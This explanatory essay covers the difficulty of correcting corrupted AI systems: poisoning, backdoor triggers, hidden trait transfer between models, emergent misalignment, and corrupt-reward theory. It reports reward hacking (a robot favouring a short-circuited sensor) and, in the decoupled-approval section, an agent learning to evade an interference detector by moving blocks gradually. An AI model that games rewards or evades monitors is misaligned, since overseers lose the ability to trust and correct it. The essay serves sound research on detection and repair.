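# Why large-scale corruption of an AI system is hard to correct without a ground truth benchmark

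## What it means for a learned system to be corrupted

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples and feedback rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters and the large language models behind chatbots are examples. Bad examples, faulty feedback or deliberate tampering can corrupt such a system. To correct it, its owner needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, but widespread corruption may also have affected the usual ways of doing so.

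### Where the behaviour sits

Most current systems of this sort are built on neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. The numbers a network multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The weights start out more or less random. For each example, the training program compares the model's output with the recorded answer and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Reinforcement learning uses feedback to change the weights in a similar way. The model tries something and receives a number, the reward, and the program shifts the weights towards actions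 that received more reward.

This procedure uses only the recorded answer. If that answer is wrong, the step moves the weights towards it exactly as it would have moved them towards the right one. Each step also changes a great many weights at once, so the effects of different examples are combined in the same weights. A programmer whose payroll program deducts the wrong amount can look for the line of code that computes the deduction, but a trained model has no such line to find.

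In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares training to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Anthropic's researchers had by then found over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that match recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized commercial model, but he thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more. Researchers have made progress in studying the insides of models, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a field that still mostly studies toy models or small fragments of large ones and has no accepted measures of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still lacks a shared formal definition of what a description of a network's mechanism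 would be. Inspection can find particular faults, but nobody can yet examine a large model in full.

Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers questions about one country's tax rules. The company trained it on statutes, official guidance and past questions with advisers' answers, then refined it using ratings from users. Many offices run identical copies. The legislature changes 12% of the rules each year.

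### Corruption and what it is easily confused with

A learned system is corrupted when bad data, bad feedback or tampering changes what it has learned, so that its behaviour departs from what its makers intended. The natural baseline for this change is what the same training would have produced from sound data and feedback, so a system can be corrupt as soon as it is trained, even if no earlier version of it was better.

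Ground truth means the correct answers, as distinct from the answers any system, person or dataset gives. For the tax assistant, it is what the law requires on the day of the question. A reference is whatever someone compares the assistant's behaviour with to judge it, such as a handbook or a senior adviser. A benchmark is a common kind of reference, consisting of a fixed set of questions with recorded answers. A reference may be wrong, and it may be out of date, as benchmarks often are. People routinely treat a good reference as the ground truth, usually without harm.

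Corruption is a much harder problem than random noise. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses ṙ for the true reward in a situation s and r̂ for the reward that the system observes, and connects the two with a corruption function, r̂ = C<sub>s</sub>(ṙ). If they differed only by noise with an average of zero, averaging more observations would shrink the error roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Corruption carries no such guarantee, because the observed reward may be wrong on average too. One of the paper's examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum, however long the robot stays there. In the tax case, suppose that the true allowance is 10,000. Typists who mis-key it at random, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, do little lasting damage.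 A popular guide that prints 12,000 is much more harmful, since further copies only make the model more confident in the wrong figure.

Drift happens when the correct answers themselves change over time. A flawless tax assistant, frozen on 1 January, would be wrong about 12% or so of the rules a year later, even though nobody had corrupted it. Drift and corruption can look the same from outside, because in both cases the assistant's answers no longer match the correct ones. Updating a system to keep up with drift also gives attackers a chance to corrupt it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes this risk for detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its normal signals shift over time. An attacker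 who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to let the real attack pass.

A goal that was badly specified from the start is a different fault, though the border is contestable. Everitt and colleagues count it as corruption. In their example, a system playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. This is not corruption on the narrower definition above, because the designers had rewarded the wrong thing and the system would have circled even with working sensors and honest data. The designers need a new goal, whereas the owner of a corrupted system needs to get back to a sound one. Some cases fall in between. If users of the tax assistant rate agreeable answers above correct ones, one could blame bad feedback or the company's decision to make user ratings the goal.

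### Where corruption comes from

Poisoning is corruption that enters through the training data. Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for deliberate attacks, but here it also covers accidents, since a wrong threshold in the data has the same effect on the weights whether someone entered it deliberately or by mistake. The simplest method is to give training examples wrong answers, and an attacker may need only a few such examples to change the model's output on a chosen case.

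Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In a 2017 attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe as the first of its kind, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as a single target class. The resulting classifier put any image with the patch into that class. A tax assistant with a backdoor might answer correctly unless the question names a certain holding company, so a tester would find the fault only by happening to include that name.

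Feedback can go wrong even when the data are clean. The program that scores the model may have a bug, or someone may deceive the human supervisor. A display error that swapped the "helpful" and "unhelpful" buttons would train the tax assistant towards the answers its users had rejected. An intruder with access to the model can also change its weights directly. Vassilev and colleagues class this as "model poisoning", but it is called "tampering" here to distinguish it from poisoning through data.

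The hardest source of corruption to see is another model. Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) started with a teacher that gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones that its developers did not intend. They had it write sequences of numbers, discarded anything that was not in plain numerical format, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Then they trained a fresh copy of the model the teacher was made from on what remained. This student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, about ten times the rate of the control models. When they instead trained a student on the teacher's reasoning about school mathematics problems, after removing every incorrect or suspicious sample,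 the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

A person checking those datasets for errors would have found none. Cloud and colleagues observed the effect only when teacher and student had the same starting model or closely matched ones. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's material covered a broad range of subjects. The mechanism is still unclear, and many of the traits in the experiments, such as a favourite animal, were very simple.

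Models that learn from one another's output can also gradually lose knowledge, which is usually called *model collapse*. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes one form, in which models lose the rare parts of the original data because generated text seldom contains them. In the tax case, models would probably lose the rules for an unusual trade before the rules for ordinary wages. Many studies have found that the error stays bounded when generated data is added to the original human data instead of replacing it.

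### Three senses of "large-scale"

Corruption can be large-scale because most of the training signal is bad. A common defence is to remove examples that look unlike the rest, on the assumption that the poisoned ones are unusual. For backdoors, Vassilev and colleagues report that such cleaning works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data than when the attack is small and stealthy. That relation presumably reverses once bad examples outnumber good ones, because the correct examples are then the outliers and the filter removes them. Developers also usually hold back part of the data to test the finished model. If most of the data are wrong, most of the test is wrong too, and a model that has learned the errors will get a high score.

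Large-scale corruption can also mean that most kinds of behaviour are affected, which can happen without much bad data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of the fine-tuned model's responses were misaligned, compared with 0% of the original model's. No similar change appeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for teaching, for example.

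*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the 20% rate comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that such rates shift substantially when someone re-scores the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that why narrow data have such broad effects is still in dispute. So the experiment is good evidence that damage can spread far from its source, but much weaker evidence about how much of a model's behaviour it typically reaches. It is still a reason not to judge one behaviour by another. The tax company cannot infer from good answers on payroll that the answers on inheritance are sound, and it cannot safely ask the assistant to grade its own work, since the grading depends on the same weights.

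In the remaining sense, most of the deployed copies are affected. The training data may be nearly all clean and the fault narrow, but the company has sent the same bad update to every office. An adviser who doubts an answer and calls a colleague across town will get the same answer from the colleague's copy, so comparing systems no longer exposes the fault. If only one office had received the update, its copy would have disagreed with the others.

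### Four tasks, and what a checksum can settle

Correcting a corrupted system involves four tasks that require different information. Suppose the tax assistant stops allowing a deduction for home offices in March. Noticing the change requires only a saved set of earlier answers. Judging whether the change is for the worse requires knowledge of the law, because the legislature may have abolished the deduction in February. Locating the fault means tracing it to a batch of documents, a run of bad ratings or a tampered file. Repairing it means changing the weights to restore the right answer without changing the other answers.

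Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning that makes a model worse overall usually shows up in standard performance figures, while poisoning aimed at a few cases is "notoriously challenging to defend against". But accuracy is measured against recorded answers, so anyone who treats a fall in accuracy as damage is already trusting those answers as a benchmark. Repair also depends on a benchmark, because retraining adjusts the weights to fit a set of answers that somebody has to supply.

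A checksum can detect changes to a file without any knowledge of the right answers. It is a short code that a program computes from the file, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different code. The tax company publishes the checksum of its weights file on the day training ends. Each office computes the checksum of its own copy, and if the two match, the office can be practically certain that nobody has altered the file since.

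Now suppose that the training data included the guide that printed 12,000 for an allowance of 10,000. If the assistant learned 12,000 and the company computed the checksum afterwards, every office would get a matching checksum and a wrong answer. The match rules out later tampering, which helps locate the fault, but it can't show whether the answer is right because the checksum is calculated only from the file. A checksum on the training data has the same limitation. Vassilev and colleagues suggest integrity protection for datasets after they have been cleaned, but this would also protect any errors that the cleaning missed.

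There are five main views on what could replace the missing ground truth. The most pessimistic is that nothing inside the system can, so whoever repairs it must bring in an outside reference. A more hopeful view is that a small trusted sample, with answers checked independently of the suspect system, is enough to correct much larger damage. Some researchers look inside the model, where corruption may leave traces that an inspector can find without knowing the correct answers. Others rely on independent copies, which can outvote a corrupted one as long as they do not share its errors. The fifth view is that the system should be restored to a version saved before the corruption began.

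## The view that corruption cannot be identified without an outside reference

Suppose every document, rating and saved answer the tax company holds gives an allowance as 12,000. The law may set the allowance at 12,000, or it may set it at 10,000, in which case every record contains the same error. The records would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which figure is correct, and someone has to check the statute.

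Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. It holds even for systems that can explore, run their own tests and choose what to look at next.

### The corrupt reward problem

In the model, an agent (a program that acts) moves around a finite set of states. Each action takes it to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. Every state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only the observed reward R̂(s) = C<sub>s</sub>(Ṙ(s)), where C is the corruption function introduced earlier. In a sound state, C leaves the reward unchanged, while in the house robot's shower it turns every true reward into 1.

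The agent knows only that the real world is one of a class of possible worlds. It does not know the true rewards or the corruption function. Its task is to collect as much true reward as it can using a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything it has seen so far.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with a policy that knows which world it is in. If the informed policy collects 80 units of reward over 100 steps and the agent collects 50, the regret is 30. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest regret across all worlds in the class.

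### The mirror-world proof

If the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Everitt and colleagues call this result a No Free Lunch theorem.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. The mirror replaces every true reward ṙ with 1 − ṙ, so the best states become the worst. It also changes the corruption function to C⁻<sub>s</sub>(x) = C<sub>s</sub>(1 − x), which undoes this reversal before applying the original corruption. The observed reward in the mirror is C<sub>s</sub>(1 − (1 − ṙ)) = C<sub>s</sub>(ṙ), the same as in the original. An agent therefore sees the same things in both worlds, and since its policy depends only on what it sees, it behaves the same way in both.

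A step with a true reward of ṙ in the original world has a true reward of 1 − ṙ in the mirror, so the total true rewards over t steps in the two worlds sum to t. Let G be the agent's expected total in the original world, and let M and m be the highest and lowest expected totals any policy could get there. The agent's regret in the original world is M − G. In the mirror, the agent gets t − G and the best policy gets t − m, because the best policy there is the one that does worst in the original, so the agent's regret is G − m. The two regrets sum to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, applying the argument to the world where this gap is largest gives the theorem.

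Suppose the shower robot can spend each of 100 steps either baking cakes or standing in the shower, and its sensor reports the maximum reward for both. In one world, the true reward per step is 1 for baking and 0 for showering. In another, these values are reversed. A robot that bakes for 70 steps has a regret of 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. If it divides its time equally, it has a regret of 50 in both, and no policy can guarantee less. A person can tell that the shower reading is the faulty one only because they know what house robots are for, and the robot's data doesn't include that knowledge.

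### Trouble with only two corrupt states

To see whether the difficulty disappears when corruption is rare, Everitt and colleagues added assumptions that make the agent's task much easier. At most q of the risky states, meaning those the designers have not made safe, are corrupt. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2. The agent can never get trapped, and it can stay in any state it chooses.

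"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" considers two idealised agents. One maximises observed reward, so it fails by seeking states where that reward is inflated, such as the shower that short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor in the paper's example. The other treats observed reward only as evidence and chooses whatever it believes will give the most true reward. This second agent has no incentive to fool its sensor, yet it can do just as badly. For both agents, the worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states.

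Suppose ten risky states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After visiting all of them, the evidence-weighing agent settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs, say the one showing 1.0. But the same readings could come from a world in which two states are corrupt and the true rewards of the states showing 0.1 and 1.0 are swapped. In that world the agent gets 0.9 less than the best state offers at every step from then on. More experience doesn't help, because the agent can observe a state's reward only from inside that state, and the reading there never changes.

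This is a worst case, and if corrupt states were scattered at random, the agent would usually avoid them. But an agent that looks for high readings does not sample states at random, and in the shower and boat race examples it preferred the corrupt state. A tax assistant trained on user ratings could likewise drift towards the few topics where a pleasing wrong answer gets the highest ratings.

An agent can partly remedy this without an outside reference by picking at random among all the states with high readings instead of going to the one with the highest. Everitt and colleagues call this quantilisation, and they prove that under the same easy conditions its regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/N))², where N is the number of states and q is the number that are corrupt. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. If a quarter are corrupt, it rises to 0.75, which is a weak guarantee.

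Another experiment tested quantilisation on a small grid with one corrupt tile and four good ones. A standard learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 per step, but its true average was less than 0.01. The quantilising agents observed about the same reward, but their true averages were between 0.67 and 0.77. Quantilisation clearly helped, but the observed rewards were too similar to show this. The method makes the agent less likely to end up on the corrupt tile, but does not identify which tile is corrupt.

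### Observing a state from elsewhere

The ordinary set-up is weak because a corrupt state is the only source of information about itself. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another, which they call decoupled feedback. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether it should stand in the shower.

Their smallest example has two states, here called rooms A and B, each with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one room is corrupt, and a corrupt room may give false readings about both rooms. Each pair below gives the reward of A, then B, with a question mark where the agent gets no reading.

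| Feedback | Readings taken in A | Readings taken in B | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent can conclude that the truth is (0, 1), because any other answer would mean that both rooms gave false readings, which the agent knows to be impossible. With ordinary feedback, it can rule out only (1, 0), the one answer that would require both rooms to be corrupt. The truth could still be (0, 1), (0, 0) if B is corrupt, or (1, 1) if A is corrupt.

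In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. A reading from a safe state is correct by assumption. Among 2q + 1 readings, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 are correct and agree with each other, which makes them the majority. In the two-room example, q is 1, so a majority would need three readings, but the agent has only two. The example worked because the two readings happened to agree. If they had differed, the agent could not have chosen between them.

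Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only when every state is safe or none is corrupt, because each state has a single observer. Learning by watching a human expert is better but often inadequate, since the expert's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues are more optimistic about having humans carefully evaluate situations when the agent is back in the laboratory, and about learning values from stories, which can describe any state from anywhere. In the tax assistant's case, a client who has just read a flattering answer rates it from inside the state, while an adviser who reviews the transcript later in another office rates it from outside.

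The condition is harder to meet when corruption is large-scale. A state cannot be observed from more than N states when only N exist, so relying on a majority of observations fails once half the states may be corrupt. That leaves only observation from a safe state. Everitt and colleagues note that even with decoupled feedback, an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way, unless further assumptions are made. This is probably the strongest form of the pessimistic view. When corruption is widespread and consistent, comparing parts of the system with one another does not reveal it, so somebody has to supply at least one source they have reason to trust.

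### Protecting a reference from the system it judges

A safe source may not stay safe if the agent can interfere with it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of decoupling for this case. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

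Suppose one action is to press a button that adds 10 to every score. In ordinary training the agent presses the button, gets a score 10 points higher, and learns to press it again. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 points go to whichever action the agent happened to ask about. Over many steps each action receives the bonus in proportion to how often the agent asks about it, and the bonus's effect on learning averages out to zero. Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected change in the policy is the same as with uncorrupted feedback, provided the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about.

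They tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and the feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The standard agent interfered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned an average return of 1.0 on the real task. An agent trained on approval of the actions it actually took interfered in 18% of episodes. With decoupling, interference fell to 6% and the average return rose to 13.7. An agent that received the true rewards through a channel it could not tamper with also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, and earned 14.8. These are averages over only two training runs, but the differences are large.

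Another agent in the same experiment trained against a detector, a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on labelled examples of interference. The detector caught every episode with interference by a separate agent that had never trained against it. The agent that did train against it eventually learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time, and interfered in 84% of episodes. So a reference that works well on one system can fail on another that has trained against it.

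Decoupling protects feedback from corruption, but the feedback must already be accurate. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, and the theory assumes that the supervisor's judgements are accurate. Uesato and colleagues also think their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. That assumption fails when an action raises the score specifically for questions about that same action, as when an assistant persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good.

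### What survives under realistic limits

The No Free Lunch theorem allows every conceivable corruption, including one that reverses all rewards and hides the reversal. Everitt and colleagues call the result "not surprising", because if anything is allowed, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. Real faults are more limited. A short-circuited sensor, for example, does not reverse the value of unrelated things such as cakes. The proof fails once a hidden reversal of all rewards is ruled out, so the theorem gives no reason to think that actual systems are beyond repair.

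It does show that any successful method depends on an assumption about the corruption that the observations cannot confirm. The later results are more useful because they help show which assumptions are enough. If each state can be observed only from inside, knowing that corruption is rare is not enough to find it, but it is enough when there are sufficiently many views of each state.

The claim that nobody can identify corruption without an outside reference is too strong if taken literally. A limit on the number of corrupt states contains no correct answers and is not a reference in the sense used here, yet it can be sufficient when combined with cross-checking. A defender of the view could correctly reply that the limit itself has to come from outside, but this seems a much smaller concession than it sounds. Establishing that fewer than half of one's sensors are broken is far easier than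 establishing the right reading for each of them. The view is much stronger when the corruption may have reached half of the sources or more, or when the same cause has affected them all.

Internal contradictions further complicate this view, because a tester can use them to find some faults without an outside reference. If the tax assistant states the allowance as 12,000 but uses 10,000 in its worked examples, the tester can tell that at least one figure is wrong without consulting the law. But the tester can't tell from the contradiction which figure to keep, and if the corruption is thorough, the assistant uses the same wrong figure everywhere and there is no contradiction to find.

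### Can language models correct their own answers?

A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it sound, so its own knowledge may be able to serve as the reference. Researchers have tested this by asking models to reconsider their answers without new information, a procedure called intrinsic self-correction. The pessimistic view goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback.

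Newer results are mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal reasoning. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 for reading comprehension. Some gains were large. The small model Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on the mathematics problems, though it also changed 19.1% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones.

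The net effect follows from an identity:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

Here A is the initial accuracy, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. A model that fixes 40% of its errors and spoils 3% of its correct answers gains 18.5 percentage points if it starts at 50% accuracy, but loses almost one point if it starts at 95%, because it then has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Measuring any term in this identity requires knowing which answers were correct, so an owner without a benchmark could not tell which case applied.

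Zhang also tested a program that predicts, from features of the first answer such as the model's confidence, whether a revision is worth making. For one model on reading comprehension, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the program selected raised it to 86.0%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. The program had learned from examples marked with the correct answers, so its training relied on an outside reference.

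Self-correction works best where a model can check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a task where answers are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed 66% of the errors on average and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On two harder collections of reasoning and expert questions, it turned right answers into wrong ones in up to 13.25% of cases. Revision still improved results on every test when the models were pooled, so it is no longer tenable to claim flatly that self-correction fails. However, the formula in the logic task is part of the question and reaches the model intact, so the model can use it as a reference, whereas a question about a tax allowance contains no comparable reference.

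It is also unclear how often models improve by recognising a mistake. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), one model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% of them, which suggests that it was mostly solving the problems again from scratch. When the researchers gave it its own guess of the error's location, the correction rate fell to 12.8%. The most accurate of the three models, at 94%, corrected the smallest share of its errors, perhaps because the errors that remain in a strong model are ones it cannot detect. However, it made few errors, so this comparison may be unreliable.

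The strongest evidence that models can correct errors without an outside reference comes from errors that experimenters planted. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a range of models often repaired altered steps in their reasoning without being prompted to. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The 14 models tested were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right result when the error appeared as their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of this gap, so the models had the knowledge to fix the error but were not using it.

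Corruption, as defined here, is in what a model has learned, while a planted error is in the output of a model whose weights may be sound. Tsui's test on errors that models had made naturally is therefore more relevant. When he presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may again have missed some of the rest by failing to use knowledge they had, but Tsui notes that the test cannot distinguish this from a lack of knowledge. None of these experiments began by corrupting a model on a large scale, so they are only indirect evidence about repair. They suggest that self-correction can recover what a model still knows. An assistant that learned the correct figure of 10,000 from the statute and then picked up 12,000 from a popular guide might recover the correct figure, but one that saw only the guide has no correct figure to recover.

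Outside feedback generally makes correction more reliable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains with and without external sources, but steadier gains with them. Even a good reference may not be enough, however. The models in *Feedback Friction* (2025) received high-quality feedback over several rounds and still levelled off below the accuracy they should have been able to reach, and the researchers could not determine why. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested small models that were given the correct answer itself and asked to repair their reasoning. Beyond a certain point, longer reasoning was still associated with lower accuracy.

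## The view that a small trusted sample is enough

Checking answers against the law takes an expert's time, so the tax company can check hundreds of answers but not the millions its assistant learned from. A trusted sample of this size is too small to retrain the assistant on, but it may be enough for the company to tell which part of the untrusted data is reliable.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) is the main theoretical support for this idea. It considers n data points, a fraction α of which come from the source of interest. It assumes nothing about the rest, which an adversary may have chosen after seeing the points from that source.

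### From one answer to a short list

Suppose the company wants to learn the average home-office deduction from old tax returns. Half of its records are real and cluster around 10,000. The other half are fake and have the same distribution, shifted to cluster around 12,000. The company can't tell from the records which half is real, because swapping the labels "real" and "fake" would leave every number unchanged, as in the mirror-world proof. Once half or more of the data may be bad, no method can guarantee a single correct answer.

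The records still narrow the true average to near 10,000 or near 12,000, and they rule out a value like 50,000. Charikar and colleagues therefore aim for a short list of candidate answers. A problem is *list-decodable* if an efficient algorithm can return at most m candidates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be within a chosen error of the truth.

The list can be short because fake data can do only limited harm without standing out. Fake points that resemble the real ones cannot move the answer far, and very different ones form their own clusters, which an algorithm can separate. To be mistaken for the real data, a fake cluster needs about as large a share of the points as the real one has. If a tenth of the data are real, there is room for only about ten such clusters.

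In *semi-verified* learning, the learner also receives a few points verified to come from the real source. Charikar and colleagues expect about log(m) verified points to be enough to pick the right item from m candidates. In the simplest case, each verified point rules out half of the remaining candidates, so four points reduce 16 candidates to one, and ten points do the same for about a thousand.

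A method that needs a few verified points can also be used without them to produce a list of candidate answers. If three verified points are enough for some task and a tenth of the untrusted data are real, about one in a thousand random triples from that data is entirely real. A learner could solve the task once for each of a few thousand triples, and the resulting list would very probably contain a good answer. With verified points, the learner doesn't have to guess which triple to trust.

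### What the error bound means

Suppose each record contains d measurements and the real records have a spread of at most σ in any direction. Given at least d/α records, Charikar and colleagues can produce a list of roughly 1/α candidate averages. With high probability, the distance from the best candidate to the true average is at most a constant times

σ √(log(2/α) / α)

Without the constant, this is 1.7σ when half the data are real, 5.5σ when a tenth are, and 23σ when a hundredth are. The list needs only one item if at least 51% of the data are real.

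The bound does not depend on the number of measurements, so the untrusted data help most when each record has many. If each record has 10,000 measurements with a spread of σ in every direction, a typical real record lies about 100σ from the average. The mean of k trusted records lies about 100σ/√k away, so getting within 5.5σ with trusted records alone would take more than 300 of them. Choosing between two candidate averages is much easier because it depends only on where the trusted records fall along the line joining the two, and they vary by only about σ in that direction. A few trusted records combined with a large, mostly bad dataset can therefore estimate the average as accurately as hundreds of trusted records alone.

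An error of several σ is still too coarse for many purposes, and more data of the same quality will not remove it. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can. Their proof covers normally distributed data with a spread of 1 in every direction. To bring the best candidate within a distance ε of the truth, the list needs about

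L = exp(log²(1/α) / ε²)

candidates, up to a constant in the exponent, and about log(L)/ε² trusted points are then enough to choose among them. If a quarter of the data are real and ε is 0.5, this gives a list of about 2,000 candidates and some 31 trusted points, again leaving out constants. If ε is 0.1, it gives about 19,000 trusted points and more than 10⁸⁰ candidates, which no computer could list. High accuracy is possible in principle, but the computation becomes unaffordable well before the trusted sample does.

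These theorems do not apply directly to a system like the tax assistant. Charikar and colleagues assume that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, but a neural network's loss is not convex. Even for a simple linear classifier, they describe their general bound as "essentially vacuous". The theorems do show that a majority of bad data does not by itself make learning impossible, at least for problems with enough structure.

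### Crowds with few reliable members

For yes-or-no questions, the reliable share can be far smaller. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) considers a crowd of reviewers who each answer r randomly chosen questions out of n. Some reviewers are reliable, and the rest may conspire. If the reliable reviewers make no mistakes and their share exceeds 1/2<sup>r</sup>, a learner can recover nearly all the answers from the reviews and a number of verified answers that does not grow with n. If each reviewer answers ten questions, the reliable share only has to exceed one in 1,024.

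Any ten questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers. Every reliable reviewer who saw those ten gives the correct pattern, so its share of the reviews is above 1/1,024. Since the shares add up to 1, at least one other pattern has a share below 1/1,024, and the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every set of ten questions leaves only a limited number of clusters of nearly identical answer sheets, and the verified answers show which cluster is right. If the reliable reviewers each get 10% of their answers wrong, the threshold rises to about one in 357. At the threshold, the other reviewers can make all patterns equally common, so the reviews contain no information.

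This requires more than n<sup>r</sup> reviewers, where each reviewer answers r of the n questions. If each answers ten of 1,000 questions, that is 10³⁰ people. The number falls to roughly a million if each answers only two, but then more than a quarter of the reviewers must be reliable.

The learner in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) needs far fewer answers because it can send the same case to several workers and then consult a trusted expert. Suppose 80% of the workers are dishonest and the rest are never wrong. If more than 80% of the crowd agree on an answer, it must be right, because at least one honest worker gave it. When agreement is lower, the learner can ask the expert and drop the workers who were wrong. Dishonest workers must therefore answer correctly or risk being caught. The number of questions the expert must answer does not grow with the size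 of the dataset.

If 80% of workers are dishonest, the theorem requires the honest ones to be wrong less than 1.25% of the time on every case. That standard is demanding for real people. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently endorsed the false statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Under the theorem, a well-meaning worker who reliably makes such mistakes counts as dishonest.

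All these methods sort data, but training has already combined the effects of the good and bad examples in the assistant's weights. To use them, the tax company would need to have kept its original data, preferably with a record of who supplied each answer. It could then filter the data using the trusted sample and train again.

### How much work an AI judge can save

A trusted sample can also measure how good the assistant is, before or after a repair. If the true accuracy is about 90%, estimating it to within three percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 384 checked answers. Developers often try to reduce this work by having another language model judge the answers. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as ground truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections.

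A small trusted sample allows a sounder correction of the judge's pass rate. Suppose the judge marks 10,000 answers and passes 93% of them. A trusted adviser then checks 200 other answers that the judge has also marked, and the judge's pass rate on those is four points higher than the adviser's. Subtracting the four points gives a corrected estimate of 89%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased or corrupted, and a poor judge only makes it less precise.

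Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many trusted labels such a judge can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail marks and the true ones. They prove that, with randomly chosen answers, no unbiased method can make n trusted labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, however many answers the judge marks. They also prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge's marks are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of trusted labels needed.

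Suppose the assistant gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and a judge fails all ten wrong answers but also fails ten right ones. The judge's marks are correct 90% of the time, yet half of the answers it fails are right. In this case ρ² is 0.44, so 100 trusted labels used with the judge are worth at most 180 without it. A judge that passed every answer would also make ten mistakes, but it wouldn't reduce the number of trusted labels needed at all.

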